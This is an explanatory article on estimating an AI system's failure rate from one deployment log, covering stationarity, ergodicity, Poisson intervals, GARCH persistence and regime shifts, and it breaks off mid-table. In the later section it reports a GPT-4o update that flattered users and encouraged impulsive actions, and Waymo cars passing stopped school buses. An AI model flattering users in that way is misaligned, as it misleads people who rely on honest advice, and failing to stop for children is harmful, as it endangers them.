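# Estimating an AI system's failure rate from one deployment history: when stationarity and ergodicity assumptions mislead

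## What do a failure rate, stationarity and ergodicity mean?

An organisation that runs an AI system usually has only one source of evidence on how often it fails, the deployment log, which is a dated record of the system's use and failures. In an invented example (real ones follow), a hospital uses a language model to draft discharge summaries for doctors to check. The model wrote 1,000 drafts a month for twelve months, and doctors found a serious error in 30 of the 12,000. It is due to write another 1,000 next month, and the hospital wants to know how many will contain a serious error.

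Most people would divide 30 by 12 and answer two or three. That is sensible, but it relies on unstated assumptions. Econometricians have names for these assumptions because they face the same problem. A share has one price history, and nobody can rerun the economy to get another. The econometrics text *Laws of Large Numbers and Stochastic Processes* treats an economic time series as a single random draw from a probability distribution, and the statistician tries to learn about that distribution by averaging over time. Whether the averaging works depends on stationarity (roughly, the odds are the same at all times) and ergodicity (roughly, one long history has the same average as all the histories that could have occurred).

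### Failures, exposure and rates

Failure rate, stationarity and ergodicity have no definite meaning until someone has decided what to count. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) identifies three elements in the definition of reliability: failure, time and environment. What counts as a failure is partly a choice. Analysts of self-driving cars often count disengagements, meaning exits from autonomous mode, even though most are nothing like a crash. A hospital that counts every misspelt drug name in a model's drafts will report a far higher failure rate than one that counts only errors that reach a patient, even if the model and drafts are the same.

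Calendar time is seldom the right time scale for measuring an AI system's failures. Hong and colleagues suggest use cycles, calls to the algorithm or miles driven. These are all measures of exposure, the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred. The failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure, at a given time and under given conditions. The reliability text *Repairable Systems Analysis* defines it as the slope of the expected number of failures, $\lambda(t) = dE[N(t)]/dt$, where $N(t)$ is the number of failures up to exposure $t$.

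The pooled rate is all failures in the log divided by all exposure. For the hospital, it is 2.5 per 1,000 drafts. We calculate the pooled rate from the log, whereas $\lambda(t)$ is a property of the system in its setting that nobody observes directly. Treating the pooled rate as if it were $\lambda(t)$ causes many problems.

Leaving out exposure causes a cruder problem. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) analysed the disengagements that four companies reported from public roads in California between December 2017 and November 2019.

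| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Fitted change in the rate per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% |

Waymo has the most disengagements of the four companies and Pony AI the fewest, but Waymo has the lowest rate per mile. Zoox has barely a quarter of Waymo's disengagements, yet its rate is about seven times as high. Incident collections usually don't record mileage. Hong and colleagues found 72 reliability-related cases among the 126 then in the AI Incident Database, but no statistical method can convert that count into a rate, because the database doesn't record how much the systems were used.

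### From a count to an interval

The usual model for a count of failures is the Poisson process, in which failures occur independently of one another at a given rate. If the rate stays at $\lambda$ over an exposure $T$, the number of failures has a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda T$:

$$P(N=k) = \frac{e^{-\lambda T}(\lambda T)^k}{k!}$$

A US National Academies report on testing defence systems calls this the nominal case that reliability textbooks cover. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so small counts vary widely relative to their mean. Even if the hospital's true rate were exactly 2.5 per 1,000, chance alone would produce no serious errors in about one month in twelve, and six or more in about one month in twenty-four.

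Of course the true rate needn't be exactly 2.5. The standard 95% interval for a Poisson mean, which Zielinski (2021) credits to Garwood in 1936, runs from

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\chi^2_{0.025}(2N) \quad\text{to}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}\chi^2_{0.975}(2N+2),$$

where $\chi^2_q(\nu)$ is the $q$-quantile of the chi-square distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom. The formula looks odd but the logic is plain. The lower limit is the mean at which a count of $N$ or more would have had only a 2.5% chance, and the upper limit is the mean at which a count of $N$ or fewer would have had only a 2.5% chance. For 30 events a table from McGill University gives 20.24 to 42.83. Dividing by exposure turns these into limits on the rate, here 1.7 to 3.6 serious errors per 1,000 drafts. The method errs on the side of caution: because counts are whole numbers, its true coverage is always above 95%, as McMaster University's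 *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* shows.

That caution covers only chance variation in the count. It assumes that failures are independent and that the rate stayed constant. In the Californian records, Pan and colleagues found that monthly counts had about twice the Poisson variance for Waymo and three times for Pony AI, even after allowing for a trend. This excess variance is called overdispersion. Cruise and Zoox were close to the Poisson value. So the independence assumption is sometimes reasonable and sometimes badly wrong, and the formula's interval looks the same either way.

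### Stationarity

Let $X_i$ be 1 if the $i$-th draft contains a serious error and 0 if it doesn't. The pooled rate is the average of the $X_i$. The sequence is strictly stationary if, for any length $\ell$, the joint distribution of $X_i, X_{i+1}, \dots, X_{i+\ell}$ is the same for all $i$. Draft 50 and draft 11,000 then have the same chance of a serious error, and three consecutive drafts are as likely to all contain one in January as in June.

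Weak stationarity requires only a constant mean, a finite variance, and a covariance between $X_i$ and $X_{i+k}$ that depends on the gap $k$ but not on $i$. For errors in drafts, this means that the chance of an error is constant, and so is the chance that two drafts a given distance apart are both wrong. The chance of three wrong drafts in a row could still change from month to month. Every strictly stationary process with finite variance is also weakly stationary, but a weakly stationary process may not be strictly stationary.

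Stationarity can depend on whether errors are counted by draft or by month. If the hospital doubled its use of the model in July, errors per month would double with no change in the model's quality, so the monthly counts would not be stationary even though the draft-by-draft sequence was.

Stationarity also allows failures to cluster and the failure rate to vary, as long as the probabilities governing these changes stay the same over time. For example, in the GARCH models that econometricians fit to share prices, today's variance of returns depends on yesterday's variance and squared return, but the process can still be stationary.

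Stationarity rules out a lasting change in the failure rate. Suppose the hospital moved to new record software at midyear and the error rate doubled, with 10 errors in the first 6,000 drafts and 20 in the last 6,000. The pooled rate is still 2.5 per 1,000, but the rate was 1.7 before the move and 3.3 after it. The best forecast for next month is about 3.3, provided nothing else changes. Cruise's record shows a more gradual change. Its fitted rate fell 7% a month over 24 months, so the rate in the last month was about a fifth of the rate in the first. The pooled rate of 0.120 per 1,000 miles is correct as an average, but it is too high to describe Cruise's cars at the end of 2019.

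In practice, stationarity is a claim about a stretch of time. *Top-Level Operational Equilibrium* (2026), which deals with the telemetry of distributed computer systems, requires the observation window to be much longer than the time the system takes to settle after a disturbance and much shorter than the time over which it drifts. Such a window does not always exist, for example when a system drifts as fast as it settles.

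### Ergodicity and the ergodic theorem

The ensemble is the set of histories that the same process could have produced. It is imaginary for a share price but can be partly real for an AI product, since a vendor may have the same model running in forty hospitals at once. One can average a quantity along one history over time, or across all the histories at one moment. A stationary process is ergodic if these two averages agree for the failure rate and for every other quantity with a finite mean that one could compute from a history.

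The formal definition of ergodicity uses invariant events, which are facts about a history that remain true however far one shifts the starting date. "This hospital keeps its notes in a format the model misreads" is such a fact if the hospital never changes the format. A process is ergodic if every invariant event has probability 0 or 1, meaning that no such fact is true of some possible histories and false of others.

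John von Neumann and George Birkhoff proved the central theorems almost simultaneously, and the proofs appeared in 1931 and 1932. According to *Ergodic theorem, ergodic theory, and statistical mechanics*, they gave a key insight into a problem then sixty years old: what entitled physicists to replace an average over time with an average over a system's possible states. In Birkhoff's version, for a stationary process with a finite mean,

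$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} X_i \;\longrightarrow\; E[X \mid \mathcal{I}] \quad \text{with probability 1,}$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is the collection of invariant events. In words: the average along a single history settles down, and it settles on the expected value given whatever is permanently true of that history. If the process is ergodic, nothing permanent sets one history apart from another, and the limit is the plain ensemble mean $E[X]$.

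This theorem is useful to anyone with only one log because it doesn't require failures to be independent, and stationarity alone ensures that the average converges to some limit. But it doesn't give how fast the average converges, which matters for short logs, so it can't establish whether twelve months of data is enough. Cosma Shalizi's online notebook *Ergodic Theory* (1999) points out that results on how large the error is after $n$ steps, or how long one must wait, often need stronger assumptions, such as mixing, which means that distant parts of a history are nearly independent.

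### Two kinds of hospital

Suppose the vendor sells the drafting model to many hospitals. The model makes 1 serious error per 1,000 drafts in half of them, where the notes are tidy, and 9 per 1,000 in the other half. No hospital moves between the two groups, and errors within each hospital are independent.

For a hospital picked at random, the process is stationary. On every date, the chance of an error in the next draft is 5 per 1,000 for anyone who doesn't know which kind of hospital it is. Yet no hospital's logged error rate converges on 5 per 1,000. After 12,000 drafts, a tidy hospital will have about 12 errors and the other kind about 108. A log with 12 errors gives an interval of 0.5 to 1.7 per 1,000, and a log with 108 gives 7.4 to 10.9. The ensemble mean of 5 lies outside both intervals.

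Any two drafts from the same hospital share that hospital's failure rate, so their covariance is $(4/1{,}000)^2$ whether they are a day or ten years apart. Even if every hospital kept its log for a century, the averages would still have a standard deviation of 4 per 1,000 across hospitals. In an ergodic process, that standard deviation would shrink to zero as the logs grew longer.

Nor can a hospital learn from its own log that the other kind exists. As *Laws of Large Numbers and Stochastic Processes* explains, a long series discloses the probabilities within one invariant event and leaves open how likely the invariant event was. The split between the two kinds could be 90 to 10 instead of half and half, and a tidy hospital's log would look just the same. (Whether any test can detect non-ergodicity from a single history is a question for the discussion of copies and replays.)

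Real hospitals may change over time. If they switch kind, in either direction, about once in twenty years, the process is ergodic and the failure rate in every log converges on 5, but only after some centuries. This makes almost no difference for a hospital with one year of records, so a vendor could not justify a forecast for it by proving that the process is ergodic.

### This deployment and other deployments

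The hospital does not need ergodicity to forecast its own failure rate. Valadier (2001), in *What Differentiates Stationary Stochastic Processes from Ergodic Ones*, argues that an observer who sees a single history is always inside one ergodic class, so predicting a stationary process is no harder than predicting an ergodic one. In Valadier's example, the Earth might have had two moons, but a weather forecaster working under one moon can ignore that possibility. Similarly, a hospital whose log has settled near 9 per 1,000 should forecast 9 and ignore the 5. Its forecast does require stationarity, or else a model of the change, such as the monthly trend that Pan and colleagues fitted or the date of a software move.

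To quote the tidy hospital's rate of 1 per 1,000 to a new customer, the vendor also needs either ergodicity or a model of how deployments differ. Without either, the quote has an even chance of being too low by a factor of nine. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) catalogues the silent failures of one production system built on language-model agents, over eight weeks and about 40 jobs. It limits its frequencies to that system, calling them "descriptive statistics of a case study, not population estimates."

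The word "non-ergodic" is also used more loosely, which blurs this distinction. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies it both where the time average converges on the wrong value and where it has no limit. Its example is a wager that multiplies the stake by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal chance. The mean stake over all gamblers grows by 5% a round, while almost every gambler's stake shrinks towards nothing. But a shrinking stake isn't stationary, and Weissman and Kraning, in *Ergodic Processes*, define ergodicity only for stationary processes. The narrower usage is better for failure rates because the remedies differ: an operator needs recent data to deal with drift, while the vendor needs data from more sites to deal with differences between them.

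The two cases are harder to separate than the hospital example suggests, because someone has to decide what counts as the same deployment. Pan and colleagues hold that reliability evidence expires when the model, the corpus or the tool chain changes. On that view, if a hospital swaps in a new model in January, its log from the past year describes a different system. The hospital then faces the same question as the vendor, which is how far one deployment's record applies to another.

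## How is volatility estimated from a single price history?

Volatility, like a failure rate, can't be observed directly. A share index gives only one return a day, so estimating the standard deviation behind that return requires returns from other days. If volatility never changed, the square root of the average squared return would be enough to estimate it. But large price moves come in clusters, so econometricians let volatility change from day to day and assume that the rule by which it changes stays fixed. This assumption keeps the process stationary and can work well for a few years of prices, but over decades it can produce large errors that are easy to mistake for real features of markets.

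### The GARCH model

Let $P_t$ be the closing price on day $t$ and $X_t = \log P_t - \log P_{t-1}$ the return, which for small moves is nearly the percentage change. The simplest GARCH model, GARCH(1,1), is

$$X_t = \sigma_t Z_t, \qquad \sigma_t^2 = a_0 + a_1 X_{t-1}^2 + b_1 \sigma_{t-1}^2 .$$

The $Z_t$ are independent random shocks with mean 0 and variance 1, so $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of day $t$'s return given everything before that day. The constant $a_0$ is positive and keeps the variance from shrinking to zero. The term $a_1 X_{t-1}^2$ makes today more volatile after a big rise or fall yesterday. The term $b_1\sigma_{t-1}^2$ carries over part of yesterday's variance, regardless of yesterday's return.

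The long-run variance takes two lines to derive. Since $Z_{t-1}$ has variance 1 and is independent of $\sigma_{t-1}$, the expected value of $X_{t-1}^2$ equals that of $\sigma_{t-1}^2$. If the process is weakly stationary, that expected value is the same number $v$ on every day, so

$$v = a_0 + a_1 v + b_1 v, \qquad\text{hence}\qquad v = \frac{a_0}{1 - a_1 - b_1}.$$

Stationarity is what allows the same $v$ on both sides. The answer makes sense only if $a_1 + b_1 < 1$. Econometricians call this sum the persistence, because it sets how fast a disturbance fades. The expected variance $m$ days ahead differs from $v$ by

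$$(a_1+b_1)^{m-1}\,(\sigma_{t+1}^2 - v).$$

In *Changes of Structure in Financial Time Series and the GARCH Model*, Mikosch and Stărică (2004) fitted the model to 750 daily returns on the S&P 500, from January 1953 to early 1956. They estimated $a_0 = 8.58\times10^{-6}$, $a_1 = 0.072$ and $b_1 = 0.759$. The persistence is $a_1 + b_1 = 0.831$, so the long-run variance is $v = 8.58\times10^{-6}/0.169 = 5.08\times10^{-5}$, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.71% a day, or 11% a year. If the index falls 3% on an otherwise average day, the next day's standard deviation rises to 1.06%. The expected excess variance then halves in under four trading days, and after ten the expected variance corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.78%.

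A finite long-run variance is more than strict stationarity requires. To see why, write the recursion as $\sigma_t^2 = a_0 + (a_1 Z_{t-1}^2 + b_1)\,\sigma_{t-1}^2$. Each day multiplies the previous variance by a random factor, so the influence of the starting value after $n$ days is a product of $n$ such factors. The logarithm of a product is a sum, and the law of large numbers applies to it. The starting value washes out if the factors shrink things on average in logarithms:

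$$E\left[\log(a_1 Z^2 + b_1)\right] < 0 .$$

Daniel Nelson's 1990 paper gives this condition for a strictly stationary solution, and Mikosch and Stărică refer to it for the GARCH(1,1) case. The condition is weaker than $a_1+b_1<1$, because the average of a logarithm is below the logarithm of the average. With normal shocks and $b_1 = 0$, for example, any $a_1$ below about 3.56 satisfies it. When $a_1 + b_1$ is exactly 1 (the "integrated" GARCH model), the process is still strictly stationary, meaning its probabilities are the same at all times, but its variance is infinite, so there is no long-run volatility to estimate.

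### What the estimation takes for granted

To fit the model, an econometrician picks trial values of $a_0$, $a_1$ and $b_1$ and a starting variance, runs the recursion through the whole price history, and scores the result by

$$-\tfrac12\sum_t\left(\log\sigma_t^2 + \frac{X_t^2}{\sigma_t^2}\right),$$

which is the log-likelihood for normal shocks, apart from a constant. A trial that puts the variance too low scores badly when a large return arrives, and one that puts it too high pays through the first term on every quiet day. A computer then searches for the values with the best score.

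The sum relies on stationarity because it uses the same three numbers in 1953 as in 1956. The claim that the best-scoring values approach the true ones as the history grows relies on ergodicity, because it requires the average score along one history to approach its ensemble mean. A stationary GARCH process with a reasonably smooth distribution of shocks meets this requirement, because the dependence between its returns decays exponentially as the time between them grows. So one history is enough to estimate the three numbers if a single GARCH process generated all of it.

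The fitting procedure does not check that condition, and sampling prices more often does not check it either. Robert Merton showed that finer sampling makes an estimate of volatility more precise, but hourly prices from 1955 do not show how volatile prices were in 1975.

### The S&P 500 after 1956

Mikosch and Stărică checked it by testing how long their 1953–56 model continued to describe the index. Within a window of 125 trading days, about six months, they measured how returns a given number of days apart vary together. They divided each measurement by the size the fitted model implies and combined the results into one statistic. The divisors stay fixed, so a window more volatile than the model implies gives a large value. In simulations of the fitted model, 99% of values fell between 0.785 and 4.9. They then moved the window through the data to December 1990, five days at a time.

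The model did well for roughly the first ten years. After that, the statistic repeatedly left the range, mostly at the top. These excursions coincided with recessions as dated by the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Apart from the recession at the start of the 1960s, all or nearly all recessions in the period came with values above the limit (the paper's word is "most"). The longest and largest excursion began in 1973, the year of the oil crisis, and lasted almost four years.

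Some of these rejections would happen by chance. With about 1,900 windows, a 1% test should give roughly 19 false alarms, and they would come in runs because neighbouring windows share most of their days. A four-year run is much too long to explain this way. But the test rejects only one particular GARCH model, and a different stationary process might also have long volatile spells.

The same four years also strongly affected the autocorrelations of absolute returns, another standard tool. These measure whether a large move today, in either direction, tends to be followed by a large move $k$ days later. Under GARCH they should fall to zero exponentially. Mikosch and Stărică computed them for lags up to 200 days, first for the twenty years to the beginning of 1973 and then with 1973–77 added. In the longer sample they fell quickly at short lags, then stayed at an almost constant positive level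 out to the longest lags. Econometricians usually interpret such a plateau as long memory.

Hualde and Nielsen (2022), in *Fractional integration and cointegration*, describe processes whose autocovariance at lag $j$ shrinks like $j^{2d-1}$, where $d$ is the memory parameter. Such a process has long memory if $d>0$ and can still be stationary if $d<\tfrac12$. With $d=0.4$, the factor $j^{2d-1}$ at a lag of 200 days is still 35% of its value at a lag of one day. Earlier researchers had found positive correlations in the index over more than 2,500 days, using prices from 1928 to 1991. Mikosch and Stărică thought it hard to believe that this series was stationary. The series spans the Great Depression and a world war, and the index grew from 90 companies to 500 partway through.

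### How an ignored shift imitates persistence

An artificial case shows where the plateau comes from. Let returns be independent and normal, with a standard deviation of 0.7% a day for twenty years and 1.4% for the next four. There is no clustering within either stretch, and no memory of any kind. Now pool the 24 years and compute the autocorrelation of absolute returns. If a share $p$ of the days has mean absolute return $m_1$, the rest has mean $m_2$, and $w$ is the average variance within a stretch, then

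$$\rho(k) \approx \frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_2)^2}{w + p(1-p)(m_1-m_2)^2}.$$

The lag $k$ doesn't appear on the right-hand side. The correlation arises only because two days in the volatile stretch are both above the pooled average, whether they are a day or a year apart. Here it is 0.14 at a lag of one day and still about 0.11 at 200 days. The small drop comes from pairs of days that straddle the change.

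Fitting a single GARCH model to such data produces a high persistence estimate because of the plateau. In a GARCH(1,1) process with finite fourth moments, the autocorrelation of squared returns at lag $h$ is $\rho_1 (a_1+b_1)^{h-1}$. With a persistence $a_1+b_1$ of 0.831, it shrinks to about a ten-thousandth of its first value within fifty days. The formula can match a flat autocorrelation only if $a_1+b_1$ approaches 1. *Structural Change and long memory in the GARCH(1,1)-model* (Krämer and Tameze Azamo, 2006) makes this argument exact for an estimator that matches autocorrelations directly, showing that as the empirical autocorrelations go to 1, the estimated persistence must go to 1, whatever the true value.

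*Neglecting Parameter Changes in Autoregressive Models* (Hillebrand, 2004) explains visually why ignoring shifts in level pushes estimated persistence towards 1. When each day's value is plotted against the previous day's, the points within a regime form a cloud whose slope is the real persistence. If the level shifts, there are two clouds, both centred on the 45-degree line because today's average equals yesterday's in either regime. A single line fitted through both clouds therefore has a slope close to 1. In a simulation of 9,000 observations with two shifts in level, the estimated persistence was about 0.30 within each segment and 0.98 for the whole series. Each shift was about seven times the standard deviation of the noise, and smaller shifts distort the estimate less. The proof for GARCH treats each day's variance as observable, and Hillebrand relies on simulations for the realistic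 case where it isn't.

If this happens in real markets, estimated persistence should rise with the length of the history, because longer histories contain more shifts. The table shows some of the published estimates from daily data that Krämer and Tameze Azamo collected. The last column is the time it takes for half of a disturbance to fade, calculated from the persistence.

| Returns | Trading days | Estimated $a_1+b_1$ | Half-life |
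|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, 1953–56 | 750 | 0.831 | 4 days |
| S&P 500, 1982–91 | 2,370 | 0.974 | 26 days |
| 30 US stocks, 1963–79 | 4,228 | 0.978 | 31 days |
| S&P 500, 1953–90 | 9,558 | 0.995 | 138 days |
| S&P index, 1928–91 | 17,055 | 0.997 | 231 days |

Across the full collection, estimated persistence clearly tends to be higher in longer samples, though there are exceptions. The yen–dollar rate had a persistence of 0.990 on only 1,245 days, while one estimate for the Singapore dollar was 0.933 on 5,313 days. The trend seems to depend on the calendar time covered, not the number of observations. Six and a half months of hourly exchange rates, about 3,000 observations, gave values between 0.34 and 0.72, while about 500 monthly observations gave values above 0.9. A single GARCH process could hardly produce this pattern. A disturbance that takes weeks to fade barely fades in an hour,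 so hourly persistence should be closer to 1 than monthly persistence.

Francis Diebold suggested in 1986 that changes of regime might explain the high estimates. Lamoureux and Lastrapes were among the first to test this on data, using the thirty stocks, in *Persistence in variance, structural change, and the GARCH model* (1990). They found that estimated persistence fell once they allowed for such changes within the seventeen years, and a simulation confirmed that GARCH estimates are sensitive to them. So the figure of 0.978, which implies that half of a shock remains after six weeks of trading, overstated how long shocks to these stocks lasted.

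Two other findings support the same conclusion and do not depend on anyone's choice of break dates. A persistence very near 1 implies that returns have nearly infinite variance, but Mikosch and Stărică note that direct studies of extreme returns find at least a finite third moment. High persistence should also make volatility easy to forecast far ahead, but Krämer and Tameze Azamo report that the better forecasts never materialised.

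After a crash, a trader who believes persistence is 0.995 when it is really 0.9 will overprice an option that expires in a year. An analyst of AI failures can similarly overestimate how long the failure rate will stay high after a burst of incidents.

### Shorter windows and models with breaks

One remedy is to fit the model to shorter histories. Mikosch and Stărică re-estimated their model every two months on the previous 508 trading days, about two years, and computed the long-run variance $a_0/(1-a_1-b_1)$ each time. It rose and fell much as the test statistic had. They took this as a sign that regular updating can capture the changes, but said this needed more study. The drawback is that for about two years after a sudden shift, every window includes days from both before and after it.

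Moving windows also make it harder to notice that a forecast has stopped working. In *Testing for a Forecast Accuracy Breakdown under Long Memory*, Kreye and Sibbertsen (2024) develop a test for a sudden loss of forecast accuracy and recommend running it on a model that is fitted once and not updated. A model that is repeatedly refitted adjusts to the change, so its errors before and after look alike. Using a model fitted once, they found that the energy crisis that began in 2021 made forecasts of European electricity prices suddenly less accurate. Results for the United States were mixed.

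The other remedy is to include the breaks in the model. James Hamilton and Raul Susmel fitted weekly returns on the New York Stock Exchange from 1962 to 1987 with a model that lets the overall level of variance switch between regimes. In *Is it really long memory we see in financial returns?*, Mikosch and Stărică compare this model with an ordinary GARCH model of the same data. The ordinary model gives a weekly persistence of 0.96, so 12% of a shock remains after a year. With switching allowed, persistence is about 0.4, and under 3% remains after four weeks. The switching model has more parameters and so can fit the data more flexibly, but a gap this large shows that the 0.96 is not a reliable measure of how long shocks last.

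### Two descriptions of one history?

Diebold, whose 1986 remark had helped start the argument, later resisted the conclusion that many drew from it. Diebold and Inoue (1999), in *Long Memory and Structural Change*, studied a series whose level stays put on most days and jumps by a random amount with a small probability $p$. They proved that if breaks are rare enough relative to the length of the sample, the variance of the series' running total grows at the same rate as under long memory. They also simulated it, 10,000 times for each setting. With 1,000 observations and $p = 0.001$, so one break on average, a standard 5% test found long memory in 52% of the samples. With 5,000 observations it did so in 98%. (The test is somewhat trigger-happy: on 1,000 observations of what was practically pure noise it still rejected 10% of the time.)

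Another of their simulations is a bigger problem for using such a test to check for stationarity. The level had a 1% chance each day of switching between two values. That process is stationary and ergodic, and its true memory is short, but the test indicated long memory in 98% of samples of 1,000 observations.

Diebold and Inoue concluded that in cases like these "structural change" and "long memory" are "effectively different labels for the same phenomenon", so there is little point in calling one true and the other spurious. They argued that even if the data really do contain breaks, a long-memory model may be a convenient shorthand that forecasts well.

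Mikosch and Stărică partly agree. They give the example of a series that alternates between 0 and 1, with spells whose lengths vary enormously. Someone who sees all 856 observations could well believe in a stationary process with long memory, while someone who sees only 300 from the middle would more naturally believe in a single structural break. A more hopeful line of work, which Shi takes up in *Can we distinguish regime switching from long memory?*, starts from the suggestion that one can separate the two after controlling for whatever causes the confusion.

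Diebold and Inoue's position is hard to fault for describing the past, but choosing between a permanent shift and long memory changes how old data should be used, and so leads to different estimates from the same prices. If volatility shifted for good in 1973, returns from the 1950s describe a market that no longer exists, and including them biases an estimate of current volatility. If the process is stationary with long memory, those same returns are legitimate evidence about the long-run level.

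A third explanation has since joined the other two. Gatheral, Jaisson and Rosenbaum (2014), in *Volatility is rough*, found that the logarithm of volatility moves in a far more jagged way from day to day than earlier models allowed. Their model of this jaggedness has no long memory, yet the usual procedures tend to find long memory in data simulated from it. They believed that this finally resolved the question. (They quote Rama Cont's earlier guess that it "may probably never be resolved".)

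Deep, Appiah and Rachev (2026), in *Memory, Roughness, and Information Persistence in Financial Markets*, still call the interpretation of persistence unsettled. They found signs of long memory, alongside the short-term roughness, in nearly all of the 115 S&P 500 stocks they studied between November 2001 and April 2026. Their estimates of memory rose substantially during the global financial crisis and again during the Covid period. A stationary long-memory process has a single value of $d$, so this looks more like the effect of a jump falling within some of the estimation windows, although estimates from short windows would vary somewhat anyway. Deep and colleagues make no claim about the cause. They use measured persistence as a forecasting aid, which is close to what Diebold and Inoue recommended, and report moderate gains that are largest in times of stress.

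A long history would still be of limited help if the long memory were real, because the standard error of an average over $T$ days would shrink like $T^{d-1/2}$ instead of the usual $T^{-1/2}$. With independent data, halving the error takes four times the history. Deep and colleagues' two estimators give average values of $d$ of 0.226 and 0.440 for the same stocks, and at those values halving the error would take about 13 times and 100,000 times the history, respectively.

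## What changes the failure rate of an AI system while it is in use?

Econometricians had only price data for judging whether volatility shifted permanently in 1973. An organisation that runs an AI system usually has more information, because many of the events that change a failure rate, such as a new release, a repair or the first day of a school term, have known dates. But several of these events often happen at about the same time, and the recorded rate sometimes changes when the actual failure rate has not.

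It helps to split the rate by situation. For situation $j$ at time $t$, let $w_j(t)$ be its share of all exposure, $p_j(t)$ the chance of a failure per unit of exposure, and $d_j(t)$ the chance that someone notices the failure and records it. The recorded rate is then

$$r(t) = \sum_j w_j(t)\,p_j(t)\,d_j(t),$$

and the failure rate $\lambda(t)$ is the same sum without the $d_j$. A new model mostly changes the $p_j$. New users or bad weather change the $w_j$, and a new reporting rule changes the $d_j$. A log of failures and total use gives only the sum.

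The changes also differ in how they unfold over time. A step is sudden and lasting, a ramp is gradual, a season recurs with the calendar, and a spike ends within hours or days. Old data may be as useful after a spike as they were before it, but after a step they no longer describe the current system.

### Releases and serving faults

New releases tend to change the failure rate abruptly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

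In a log of sycophantic answers, the rate would have jumped on the Friday and dropped by the Tuesday. Nobody kept such a log, so the size of the jump is unknown. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and its other measurements looked good, including a trial in which a small group of users liked the new version. The only warning came from a few expert testers, who felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

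This was one of five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or one roughly every ten weeks. Releases now come faster. In November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis noted that Gemini 4 Neon was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, so the releases were about 16 days apart. If the hospital from the earlier example switched models that often, each model would write about 540 discharge summaries. At 2.5 serious errors per 1,000 summaries, each model would make one or two, far too few to estimate its error rate. An operator can reduce this problem by staying on one version for as long as the vendor offers it.

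An AI system's failure rate can change even when the model version stays the same, because the servers and software that run the model also change. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes a routing error that began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. The model stayed the same throughout, but on 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic balanced load between servers increased the share of misrouted requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September.

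These figures are not failure rates, since a misrouted request could still get a good answer. If a share $s$ of requests goes to the wrong servers, the failure rate is

$$\lambda = (1-s)\,p_0 + s\,p_1,$$

where $p_0$ is the chance of failure on the right servers and $p_1$ the chance on the wrong ones. Anthropic published neither, but suppose they were 2% and 6%. Misrouting 0.8% of requests would then raise the overall rate from 2% to 2.03%, which few operators could detect. At 16% it would be 2.64%, which could pass for a bad week. Anthropic's experience was similar. It found the first complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and when complaints jumped on 29 August it did not at once connect them with the load-balancing change.

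The error also affected some customers much more than others. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people got a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing. An average over all requests would not have described either group well.

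### Changes in surroundings

A model can stay the same while the cases it handles change. In *Beyond P-Values*, Chakraborty (2026) simulated a year of use of a medical risk model as the outcome it predicts gradually changed in frequency. The AUC, which is the chance that a patient who has the outcome gets a higher score than one who does not, stayed at about 0.83 all year. After the fourth month, calibration error, the average gap between the predicted probability and the true one, rose from 0.02 to 0.12. By the end of the year, a prediction of 10% could easily mean a true risk of 22%. A hospital that checked only the AUC would have missed the rise in calibration error.

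A simulation can't show how often or how fast this happens. Chakraborty reports that several sepsis models in real hospitals drifted in this way during the Covid pandemic, underestimating the risk of patients with unusual symptoms, but gives no figures. A gradual change has been measured in Cruise's disengagement rate, which fell 7% a month, though better software and changes in where the cars drove could both have contributed.

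Users can also change what they use a system for. OpenAI observed in May 2025 that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more often than a year before. Flattery does more harm to someone deciding whether to stop taking a medicine than to someone drafting a birthday invitation. The harm per conversation could therefore have risen over that year even if the model's tendency to flatter had stayed the same.

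Some changes in a system's surroundings cause a spike in failures. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but the software sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests created a backlog. Cars waited for responses on streets that were already jammed. The Voice of San Francisco reported that city officials later cited Waymo's own count of 1,593 stoppages. Each lasted at least two minutes, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026).

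The same procedure had worked in smaller outages. Suppose remote workers can answer 100 requests an hour. They will keep up with 90, but if 150 arrive, the backlog will grow by 50 every hour until the power returns or the cars leave the road. The chance that a car stalls at a dark signal therefore depends on how many other cars need help at the same time, and a rate estimated from small outages would have been far too low for this one. Waymo paused its service that evening, so most of the spike would take up a day or less in a log.

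### School buses in Austin

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children, but Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so in Austin in the autumn of 2025. The case involves a software release, a season and a repair.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August. Waymo's software already had a feature that kept its cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted what other vehicles would do. As a result, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

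| Date | Event | Violations in Austin so far |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August 2025 | School year begins | 0 |
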